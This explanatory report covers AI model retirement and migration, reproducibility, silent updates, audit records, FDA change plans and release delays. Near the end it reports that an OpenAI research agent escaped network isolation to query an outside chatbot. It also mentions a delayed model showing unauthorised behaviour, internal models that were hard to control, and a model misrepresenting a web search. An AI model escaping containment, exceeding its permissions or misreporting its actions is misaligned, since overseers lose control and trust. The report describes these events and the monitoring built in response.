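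Longer notice probably does help. The table gives Kim's unadjusted figures for some of the retirements.

| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Migrations found | Made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
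| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by more than 60%. That estimate warrants caution because retirements with about six months' notice had very different results. The best result also came from the Assistants API, which was a service for building chat assistants rather than a model. Developers had to rewrite their code to leave it, which may have led them to plan ahead.

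A firm shutdown date may matter too. In the week after three of the Claude shutdowns, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in a typical earlier week. Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and migrations away from it continued at 23 to 29 a week, with no rush around either date. Kim couldn't tell whether this was because Google had closed the model gradually or because few of the projects depended on it.

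The study probably overstates how often developers are late. One of its search terms was "model_not_found", an error that developers mostly see after a shutdown. Kim also excluded commits made more than 30 days before a retirement was announced, so developers who had already upgraded by choice don't appear. But projects that never migrated are also missing. The sample contains only public code, and a bank with a support contract may well do better.

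### What broke and what developers changed

Most changes were small, with the median migration touching two files and adding 14 lines. In 94% of cases developers had to edit source code, because they had written the model's name there instead of in a settings file. The median was six new lines for applications that only send prompts and 693 for those built on a fine-tuned model, since a new base model makes the old fine-tuning useless. However, Kim found only 62 migrations involving fine-tuned models.

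The line counts leave out testing, which should be most of the work. Only 8% of the matched commits changed a prompt, and 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression test. Some developers may have tested without saying so, but most seem to have only replaced one model name with another.

A request to a retired model normally returns an error, but in 14 of 180 real migrations the application hid it. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The imaginary insurer's code could also hide the error, because it sends every blank answer to an investigator. All claims would then go to investigators, and staff might first suspect a wave of fraud.

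Some teams had prepared by routing their requests through software that could switch between models. This made the change smaller, but 70% of those teams' migrations were still late. Among commits that named a new model, only 8% moved to a different provider.

### Why Kim considers retirement harsher than library deprecation

Software library maintainers also deprecate functions, but the old function usually keeps working for at least one more release, and a user who ignores the warning can stay on the old version indefinitely. Kim cites earlier studies of Java and Smalltalk, which found that many developers never react to deprecation. Users of a hosted model can't keep using the old version, because every request to it fails from the shutdown date.

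Kim is right about the difference, but it comes more from hosting than from AI. Any service that runs on its provider's computers can stop working when the provider shuts it down, as the Assistants API did, while downloaded weights keep working. Google's redirected model names are an exception, since requests for them don't fail.

### A better average can hide new errors

Suppose the insurer tests its old model and the replacement on the same 100 claims. The old model gets 90 right and the new one gets 92.

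| | Right with new model | Wrong with new model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with old model | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Wrong with old model | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

As with the hospital's patch, the corrected errors offset the new ones in the total, so it doesn't show that one in fifteen of the answers that used to be right is now wrong. The new errors may also do more damage than the old ones. For example, the insurer's staff might have learned to double-check water damage claims, where the old model was weak, but the six new errors could all be in theft claims.

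Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, looked for this pattern in three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 public test questions, 50 times each, on graduate-level knowledge, competition mathematics and following instructions. They counted a question as a regression only if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

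Comparing each pair of models on each subject gave nine comparisons. The average score rose in six of them, but in those six the newer model did worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. The largest rise was in mathematics, where GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4, doing better on 17% of the questions and worse on 6%.

The repetition was necessary. In a single run chosen at random, only 87 of the 202 regressions showed up as answers that changed from right to wrong. Another 88 answers changed the same way in that run, but the full data did not confirm any of them as regressions. A developer who runs a test suite once on each model will therefore miss many real regressions and investigate many false ones.

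Some regressions affected only format. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on instruction following under strict marking, but almost the same when the marking ignored small formatting slips. A person might not notice these slips, but a program that expects a particular layout could fail.

These rates are probably higher than most businesses would see, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were neither always right nor always wrong. Fewer answers would change on routine claims that are easy for both models. Xu and Wu also studied only one company's models.

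### How GitLab manages a migration

GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, uses models from several providers in its coding tools. Under its published *Model Migration Process*, a central team watches for retirement announcements, lists the affected features and evaluates possible replacements. The team responsible for each feature then adjusts its prompts and tests the new model. It turns the model on for a small share of users, checks the results and gradually adds more users. A software switch lets the team return to the old model if something goes wrong.

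GitLab allows one to two weeks for a simple update from the same provider, and one to two months for a new provider or a major version with breaking changes. It aims to finish two to four weeks before the provider's cutoff. With Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days, that leaves 32 to 46 days for the work, which is plenty for a simple update but too little for a two-month migration.

GitLab moved its chat tool to Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2025 more quickly than its procedure suggests. GitLab's *Claude 4.0 Sonnet Duo Chat Rollout Plan* called for a pause or rollback if responses became slower or users accepted fewer suggestions. In a test on questions about GitLab's documentation, the new model scored 2.95 against its predecessor's 3.05, a difference that may be noise, since the plan doesn't give the number of questions. Its median response took 22.5 seconds instead of 20, which met GitLab's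 own condition for a pause or rollback, but GitLab still planned to use it for those questions. GitLab also enabled the model in its chat agent for everyone one day after staff began trying it.

GitLab's safety margin gives its customers less time to migrate. On 31 October 2025, GitLab (2025) told them it would drop Claude Sonnet 3.7 in mid-January, about five weeks before Anthropic retired the model. They had 76 days' notice, while Anthropic's direct customers had 114. Customers who haven't chosen a model may get no notice, because according to GitLab's *Agent Platform AI models*, the company can change a default model without telling users, even if they haven't updated GitLab itself. If it removes a model that a customer did choose, the feature switches to the default.

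### The case for moving sooner

A forced migration can leave a company better off. Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers about 5.3 million questions a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts et al., 2026) describes how the company compared eleven candidates and chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for most of the work. On Verint's own test, Qwen gave correct answers an estimated 10 percentage points more often than Haiku, with a 90% interval from 4 to 16 points. It was also cheaper and faster. The old prompt still worked well, and none of the rewritten prompts tested on another candidate was clearly better.

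Some newer models did worse, though. Amazon's Nova Micro was about nine points worse than Haiku on the same test, and two OpenAI models couldn't follow the required output format. Verint also needed a second model to process files. Its internal test had only 51 examples, and Casey and colleagues compared averages, so Qwen may have introduced errors that they didn't count. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models and has had to repeat this work roughly every 12 months.

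Tursio, a company whose software turns questions into database searches, found that its prompts worked slightly less well with newer models, but it could repair the loss. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k, but only 97.3% with GPT-4.5 preview and 98% with GPT-4.1. The newer models sometimes invented column names, or failed to sort results by date when a user asked for a trend "over time". With more explicit prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. Tursio had therefore fixed the faults its tests could detect, and it built another set of 110 questions from real use to prepare for the next migration.

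Staying on an old model also has drawbacks. GitLab's *Docs* (2026) describes a customer that ran GitLab on its own servers and was still using Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it was the default there. Automatic reviews of large code changes kept failing because the prompts slightly exceeded the model's 200,000-token limit. Several GitLab employees spent about a week finding the cause. Switching to Sonnet 4.6 solved the problem.

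In *Model Deprecation*, the database specialist way0utwest (2026) points out that newer models are often cheaper, and that Sonnet 5.5 costs less than Sonnet 4.5. Moving from Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and then to 5.5 had not disrupted the writer's work, but the writer couldn't decide whether two or three small upgrades over 12 years are better than a single large one.

In Xu and Wu's data, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 caused 56 regressions, and moving on to GPT-5.6 Sol caused another 77, for a total of 133. Going directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol caused only 69, because some of the changes in the first step reversed in the second. A customer who skipped GPT-5.5 would have had about half as many new errors. This is some evidence for a slow channel, but the three models came out within a few months of each other. A jump across three years of releases could be much harder, and the customer would go without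 the improvements in the meantime.

Kim's sample gives little support to the remaining worry that pinning lets people put off migration work until a deadline forces it. Both researchers named a pinned snapshot as the immediate cause of failure in just 6 of 118 real migrations, and developers postponed the work whether or not they had pinned a dated version. A model with three years of support would give them fewer deadlines, but they might be just as late for each one unless the provider also gave long notice and a firm date.

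### Research that nobody can run again

Businesses can benefit from a better replacement, but a scientist checking a published experiment needs the model that produced it. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such models disappear. The study examined 74,029 papers from 2018 to 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Gemma, an open-weight model, read each paper and listed every model the researchers had run. A manual check of 100 papers found about 95% of the extracted names correct, and a second model agreed with Gemma about 97% of the time.

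Dong and colleagues found 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, including nearly half of all papers since 2023. OpenAI's models appeared in 95% of the 20,575. The researchers then matched the model names to the providers' published retirement dates, as of 24 June 2026.

| Closed-model papers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used at least one deprecated model | 14,723 | 71.6% |
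| Used at least one model that had shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Used only closed models that had shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The 71.6% figure overstates the problem for many of the papers. A study that compared ten models and lost one can mostly be repeated, and a deprecated model may work for several more months. For the 1,348 papers in the last row, nobody can rerun any of the closed-model experiments through an official service. The number of such papers has probably grown since June, because OpenAI's October shutdown included old versions of GPT-4, which 6,513 of the papers name.

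Only 14% of the mentions of closed models specified an exact snapshot. For a bare name such as "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues used the retirement date of the whole model family, so some papers may be in the wrong row.

They propose a checklist for authors. For every model, a paper would state the exact version, its role in the study, the date of use, the prompts and settings, and the number of runs. For hosted models it would add:

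- the service through which the researchers reached the model
- whether the provider has announced a retirement date
- how others could check the work after retirement, for example from published outputs or with a named open-weight substitute
- the amount of use and its approximate cost.

None of the four existing checklists the paper compares covers retirement dates or plans for checking the work afterwards. The paper recommends that reviewers treat these items as information and not as grounds for rejection, partly to protect researchers with small budgets. It also calls for public investment in open models.

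Biomedical research has a similar problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) identified 8,931 uses of a model in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42% of cases, the provider had retired the model before publication or was due to within two years. The paper treated GPT-4o as having no retirement date, but OpenAI has since set one in January 2027, which could raise that figure by up to 15 percentage points. The paper also used a GPT-4o snapshot to read the abstracts, so its own method depends on the same model. By contrast, anyone can still download the model that Dong and colleagues used.

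Models can also be retired much faster than these averages suggest. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested fifteen models through a hosted service in early June 2026 and reports that ten of them were gone by 17 August. The raw answers survived, so other researchers can still check the scoring, but they can't ask those models new questions through that service.

Keeping every model available would not by itself make the research reproducible. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two software conferences. Fifty supplied no code or data, or too little to use. Only 18 used OpenAI models and seemed to provide everything needed. Angermeir and colleagues got five of those running and fully reproduced none. Retired models were an obstacle for five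 of the 18, but missing files and unspecified software versions each affected six.

Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce several results, including one paper's finding that GPT-4 correctly translated about 80% of a set of Python programs into other languages. The paper didn't say which version of GPT-4 it used. Using the June 2023 snapshot, they got between 46% and 55%, and couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the choice of snapshot.

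Researchers also abandon models that still work. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models across more than 108,000 papers that cited them. The time a model's use stayed above half its peak was 23% shorter for each later year of release. The year of release predicted a model's lifespan better than whether its weights were open, so retirement can't be the main cause. Most researchers evidently want the newest model for new work. They need an old one only occasionally, to check an earlier result, and limited access to preserved models could meet that need at a much lower cost than full service.

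## Whether the model that was tested is the model in use

A model can keep its name while the system around it changes, so an auditor may not realize that the system has changed since it was tested. A model's retirement is easier to notice, though it prevents researchers from rerunning experiments on that model.

A safety report describes one version of a model, usually just before launch. Customers then use the deployed system for months, while the provider can keep adjusting it. If the report gives a 99% refusal rate for some kind of dangerous request, customers can rely on that figure later only if nothing relevant has changed or somebody has repeated the test with the same result.

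*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as one that noticeably changes how a system behaves and that the provider doesn't publicly disclose. OpenAI's accidental cut to GPT-5.2's reasoning time was at first silent in this sense.

### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts that serve models from several developers: Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

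The scorecard has 29 questions for the companies, on subjects such as version names, changelogs, retirement, and safety evaluations, and four more for hosts. The researchers used only public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. One person did all the scoring and recorded the evidence for each answer, and a co-author checked whether the evidence justified the scores. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples.

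The average company scored 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23, and Meta lowest with 8. The table shows the results that matter most to an auditor.

| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| A version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| New safety evaluations for major releases | 6 of 9 |
| Documentation of an exact version that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
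| Notes on changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 of 9 |
| Notes on changes that affect safety | 2 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but outsiders can't tell whether the results apply to the system they are using. Six companies repeat their evaluations for major releases, but outsiders learn little from this about the smaller changes in between.

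OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, for example, gives detailed scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while developers use a snapshot named `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The report doesn't identify the snapshot that produced the scores, so an auditor has to guess whether it is the one developers use.

Anthropic came closest to meeting the standard. Each of its newer model names refers to one fixed version, and it says it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest among several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Using the highest figure is a cautious way to estimate risk, but an auditor who tested the released model might get a lower one.

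The auditor would also have to take Anthropic's word that the name refers to the weights the company tested. The zero for confirming the served model therefore reflects two shortcomings. OpenAI could fix the first by printing a snapshot name in its safety reports, but it is harder to prove to an outsider which weights are running.

Replicate partly solves this problem by identifying each deployment with a hash, a short code that is calculated from the deployment's files and changes if any of them change. An auditor can note the hash and request the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall regard this as a way to verify that two versions are identical, although customers still have to trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash.

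Chatbot users get the least information. None of the seven companies with a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses, and only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its changelog for developers. A regulator that sees a harmful answer in an app can't tell whether businesses using the API have the same model.

Test results can also depend on the host. Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't, so a test of GPT-5 through one service may not hold for the other. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* that a model can look harmless at full precision and behave differently after rounding. Together AI is the only host that publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Hosts can also help auditors who need a retired model. Amazon listed Claude 3 Haiku until 10 September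 2026, 143 days after Anthropic retired it.

Auditors could run their own tests on the served system, but Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of service of six of the nine companies might restrict this. Cohere explicitly forbids benchmarking. The other five restrict competing uses, which could include benchmarking by a rival. A bank that tests a model it buys isn't a competitor, so the count of six probably overstates the obstacle for ordinary customers.

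The study measures disclosure, so a low score doesn't show that a company secretly changed anything. Nor does the study estimate how often silent updates happen. Access to Meta's API was limited for part of the study. The paper also has small inconsistencies. For instance, four companies describe behaviour changes according to the text, but only three do according to the scores.

### Three triggers for disclosure

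Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers:

- If a model's abilities or refusals shift by more than a set amount, or it gains a new dangerous ability, the provider repeats the full safety evaluation.
- If its answers to a large, fixed set of prompts drift beyond a set limit, the provider updates the documentation.
- If the provider changes a component such as the system prompt, a filter or a tool, it discloses the change within a fixed time.

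Another proposal would legally protect people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.

The first two triggers are weak because the paper gives only illustrative thresholds, and because a provider could keep its answers to known test prompts steady while other answers drifted. Changing the prompts regularly or keeping some secret would reduce this second problem. The third trigger is much easier to apply, because a provider knows when it has changed a filter without measuring anything. But it could produce a very long list, and users could struggle to pick out the entries that matter, as they do with the kernel's CVEs.

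### One audit and two later changes

A hypothetical audit of the insurer's claims system shows what pinning can and can't do. The auditor tests whether the system treats customers who write in a second language fairly. In February, the auditor gives it 2,000 old claims known to be honest, half from native speakers and half from second-language writers. The system sends 40 from each group to an investigator. The audit report names the pinned snapshot.

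In May the provider tightens its violence filter, and some assault claims go to an investigator because their answers come back blank, as in the earlier example. In June the insurer adds a line to its system prompt about watching for inconsistent descriptions. In September, after customers complain, the auditor reruns the same 2,000 claims. The table leaves out the small differences that can occur between any two runs.

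| Run | System prompt | Provider's filter | Native speakers investigated | Second-language writers investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Old | Old | 40 | 40 |
| September | New | New | 55 | 85 |
| September, old prompt restored | Old | New | 55 | 55 |

Because the insurer pinned the snapshot, the weights should be the same in all three runs, so the auditor can restore the old prompt and see that the new line caused 30 extra investigations, all of second-language writers. If the insurer had used an alias, a new model could also have been responsible, and the February model might no longer have been available for comparison.

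The auditor can't restore the old filter, because the provider controls it. The insurer's logs contain 15 blank answers in each group, which suggests a filter, but only the provider can confirm what changed and when. Without the date of the change, the insurer doesn't know how many months of claims to review.

The February report was accurate, and the snapshot it named is still in use. Anyone who checked only the snapshot's name in September would have concluded that the system still treated both groups alike.

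### The record an audit needs

The record kept for an audit should cover every layer that can change an answer, which is more than Badagi and colleagues recommend recording for each output.

| Layer | What to record | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The snapshot name, and a hash if there is one | The provider; customers see the name |
| System prompt | The exact text, including anything the provider adds | The customer and the provider |
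| Filters | The version and settings of each filter | Whoever runs the filter |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and API version | The customer, or the provider for defaults |
| Tools and documents | The version of each tool, manual or database | Mostly the customer |
| Serving software | The host, the software version and the numerical precision | The provider or host |

The insurer would also need a dated change log. Each entry should state what changed, when the change took effect and which tests were repeated. If the insurer had required a retest before closing the June entry, it would probably have found the unequal treatment before customers did. The insurer should also record the identifiers from the table with each claim decision, so that an auditor can match a decision made on 12 June to the configuration in use that day.

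Providers have some reason not to publish all of this. Batzolis and colleagues point out that very detailed records of a system's components can help attackers, and that people can forge such records. A provider could instead publish a version number and date for each filter and show the rules to auditors in confidence. The insurer would have known which claims to review from the date alone.

### Version pinning in finance

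Some financial firms may already have part of this record. FINOS, a foundation for open-source work in finance, publishes AI controls that firms can adopt. One of them, *AI Model Version Pinning*, sets out what a firm should demand from its supplier and what it should do itself.

The supplier should number its versions clearly, explain what changed in each one and give notice before retiring it. It should let the firm choose a version, keep using it for a reasonable period and test the next one before switching. FINOS adds that "production systems should not be forcibly updated by the supplier". Google's redirection of old Gemini names to new models would break that rule. A large bank may be able to write these terms into a contract, but a small firm usually has to accept the supplier's standard policy.

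Someone at the firm approves a specific version for each application and records the reasons. Before an upgrade, the firm tests the new version's performance, fairness and security, and checks that it works with the firm's other systems. The firm then introduces the new version gradually and keeps a tested way to return to the old one. It can return only while the supplier still serves the old version, so it has to upgrade well before that version's retirement date.

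FINOS also asks firms to keep an inventory of their models and to log which version produced each decision. Regular audits check that every application is running its approved version. The imaginary insurer would have passed such an audit in September, because its snapshot never changed. FINOS does tell firms to monitor pinned models for worsening results, which might have revealed the extra investigations. Firms could cover much of what these checks miss by treating the system prompt as part of the approved version and asking suppliers for filter versions.

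### Planning changes before a medical device is on sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to AI medical devices before they are made. Normally a manufacturer needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law of December 2022 allows the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

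FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for making and testing the changes, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA's 2025 version of the guidance keeps these parts. It also includes a flowchart and examples to help manufacturers decide when they still need to apply, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

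The protocol covers the data, retraining, tests and how users will learn about an update. The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain its model on data from new patients or make it work with another brand of scanner.

| Change | Does the manufacturer need to apply again? |
|---|---|
| Too minor to need authorisation in any case | No, but it must document the change |
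| In the plan, and passes the planned tests | No |
| In the plan, but the manufacturer departs from the protocol | Probably, before releasing the change |
| Outside the plan, and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Yes |
| A new intended use | Yes, because a plan can't cover this |

If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order. The FDA also recommends that the labelling tell users that the device has a plan and, after an update, describe what changed and how well the device now performs. Few of the AI companies in the *Silent Updates* study give customers comparable information about changes to an existing model.

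Most manufacturers weren't using these plans in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 such devices authorised that year, of which 28 (16.7%) had a plan. More than half of the 28 were in radiology.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, reads CT scans of the lungs and suggests whether a patient has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease that doctors find hard to distinguish from similar ones. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, which summarises the original authorisation, credits the device with only a "small probable benefit". The FDA disagreed with part of the study design and required another study once the device was on sale.

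The FDA cleared Fibresolve with a change plan on 7 November 2025 (FDA, 2025). Under the plan, Imvaria can change the model's architecture, train it on new data and add inputs such as age, sex and lung-function results. The device must still use the CT scan, and a new version must do at least roughly as well as the old one in statistical tests chosen in advance.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Imvaria, describes the first update. Version 2 adds a second model that considers the scan along with the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the device uses version 1. The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study.

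| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients whom it correctly did not flag | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

To pass, version 2 had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse on either measure, after allowing for chance. Its estimated gain in identifying the disease was 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 9.1. It passed easily on both measures.

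The two versions gave different results for ten patients. The totals imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's mistakes but made two new ones, even though the update had been carefully tested. The 10-point margin is also generous, since a loss that large would mean missing about eight more of the 83 patients with the disease.

Using the same patients makes the comparison fair, but the data come from 2005 to 2018 and may not represent modern scans. If Imvaria tests every future update on these 300 patients, an update could eventually pass by luck. The same could happen with a language model that is repeatedly patched and retested on the same data.

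### Planned changes compared with fixes only

Debian's freeze rules would have kept version 2 out of a release, because a second model and extra inputs are new features. The FDA's system accepts new features if the manufacturer described them in advance and the tests go well. However, a plan can cover only what the manufacturer foresaw. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* notes that makers of innovative AI devices often can't predict which changes they will need. A fixes-only rule allows repairs for unforeseen faults, but it excludes improvements even when they were expected.

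For AI models, a fixes-only rule is also hard to enforce. A developer may intend an update only as a fix, but retraining a model to correct one fault can change its other answers. The FDA's approach of judging an update by tests chosen beforehand suits models better, because nobody has to understand the change to the weights.

It works for Fibresolve partly because the device reads one kind of scan and gives one of two answers, "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". No provider could write comparable tests for everything people ask a general-purpose model, but a business could write them for its own application. The insurer might decide in advance to accept a new snapshot or prompt if at least 98% of decisions on a set of test claims stay the same or improve, and if no group of honest customers faces noticeably more investigations. The June prompt change would have failed the second condition.

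For a slow channel, a provider could combine the two rules. It would change a model only to correct faults, including unforeseen ones, and release each correction only if it passed tests published beforehand.

### What the law requires when a model changes

For high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, the EU's AI Act has a rule similar to the FDA's. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider defined and documented during the first assessment are exempt. The Act doesn't specify how detailed those definitions must be.

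The EU's separate law on medical devices doesn't yet provide for change plans, but a proposed reform would add them. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* explains that, at present, the cost of a new assessment often leads manufacturers to leave the AI model unchanged once a device is on sale. Doctors then have a pinned model, but its accuracy can gradually decline as patients and medical practice change. A slow channel carries the same risk, because developers may leave a faulty model unchanged if getting a correction approved is too expensive.

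Developers of general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude have different duties under the Act, including keeping their technical documentation up to date. Abraham and Bucknall criticise the EU's rules for using terms such as "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining when a provider must disclose a change or repeat an evaluation. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning and wouldn't cover edits to a system prompt, which require no training.

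California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Tightening the filter in the insurer's case probably wouldn't count as substantially modifying the model, and the law doesn't cover the insurer's change to its prompt because the insurer doesn't develop frontier models.

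## Whether delay before release and longer service make AI safer

Rules about modifying a model mostly apply once people are using it. A cautious company also has to decide when to release a model and when to withdraw it. It could hold each new model back for longer or serve each old model for longer. Debian does both, but an AI company could do either alone.

Delaying release gives a company time to find faults in a new model before the public uses it. Keeping an old model in service longer means customers don't have to switch, but they remain exposed to any faults it has.

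### How OpenAI holds a model back

OpenAI set out its procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news account of the document, reports that a model passes through three stages and that OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main safeguards |
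|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees, with access to the internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and internal systems | Alignment (training the model to behave as intended), classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigations afterwards |

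OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. The isolation failed on 20 September, when an agent working on a training task that involved searching found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that staff use of the most advanced models resumed along with training.

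Monitoring now halts a job automatically if a model reaches the internet, and a central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures make research safer but don't lengthen the testing a model gets before release.

OpenAI would eventually like each review to rest on a safety case, which *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines as a comprehensive, structured argument about risk, based on evidence. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI wants one before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), well before anyone considers a release. For now it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Its reviewers therefore have test results and guidelines, but not yet the kind of argument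 an aircraft regulator would expect.

OpenAI has held back at least one model close to release. On 28 September it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

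That delay had no fixed length and would end when a standard was met. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had argued for this approach in August, after an earlier pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she describes pacing as giving a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Debian combines a standard with a minimum wait. A standard is better than a fixed wait if the company can measure what matters, but a minimum wait is useful when it can't, because it gives people time to notice faults that no test covers.

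Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that more time will be enough. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that those models had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common each view is.

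OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. It also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Which faults appear during a wait

Delaying a model's release helps find faults only if people or programs use the model during the delay, as with packages in Debian unstable. They are more likely to find a fault if it occurs often and if their testing closely resembles real use.

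OpenAI has tested whether a model's misbehaviour in ordinary conversations can be predicted before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer from each and had an unreleased model write a new one. Another model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. After release, the researchers repeated the count on real traffic. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

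In 84% of cases where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts also covers, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts.

The method would also have caught a new fault that OpenAI missed when it released GPT-5.1. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had searched for something. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecast for this fault was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, while the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error probably came from differences between the test system and the real one, which waiting longer in the same test system wouldn't have corrected.

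Rare faults are even harder to catch. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a test of 1 million. The chance is about 10%, and a company would need to test about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

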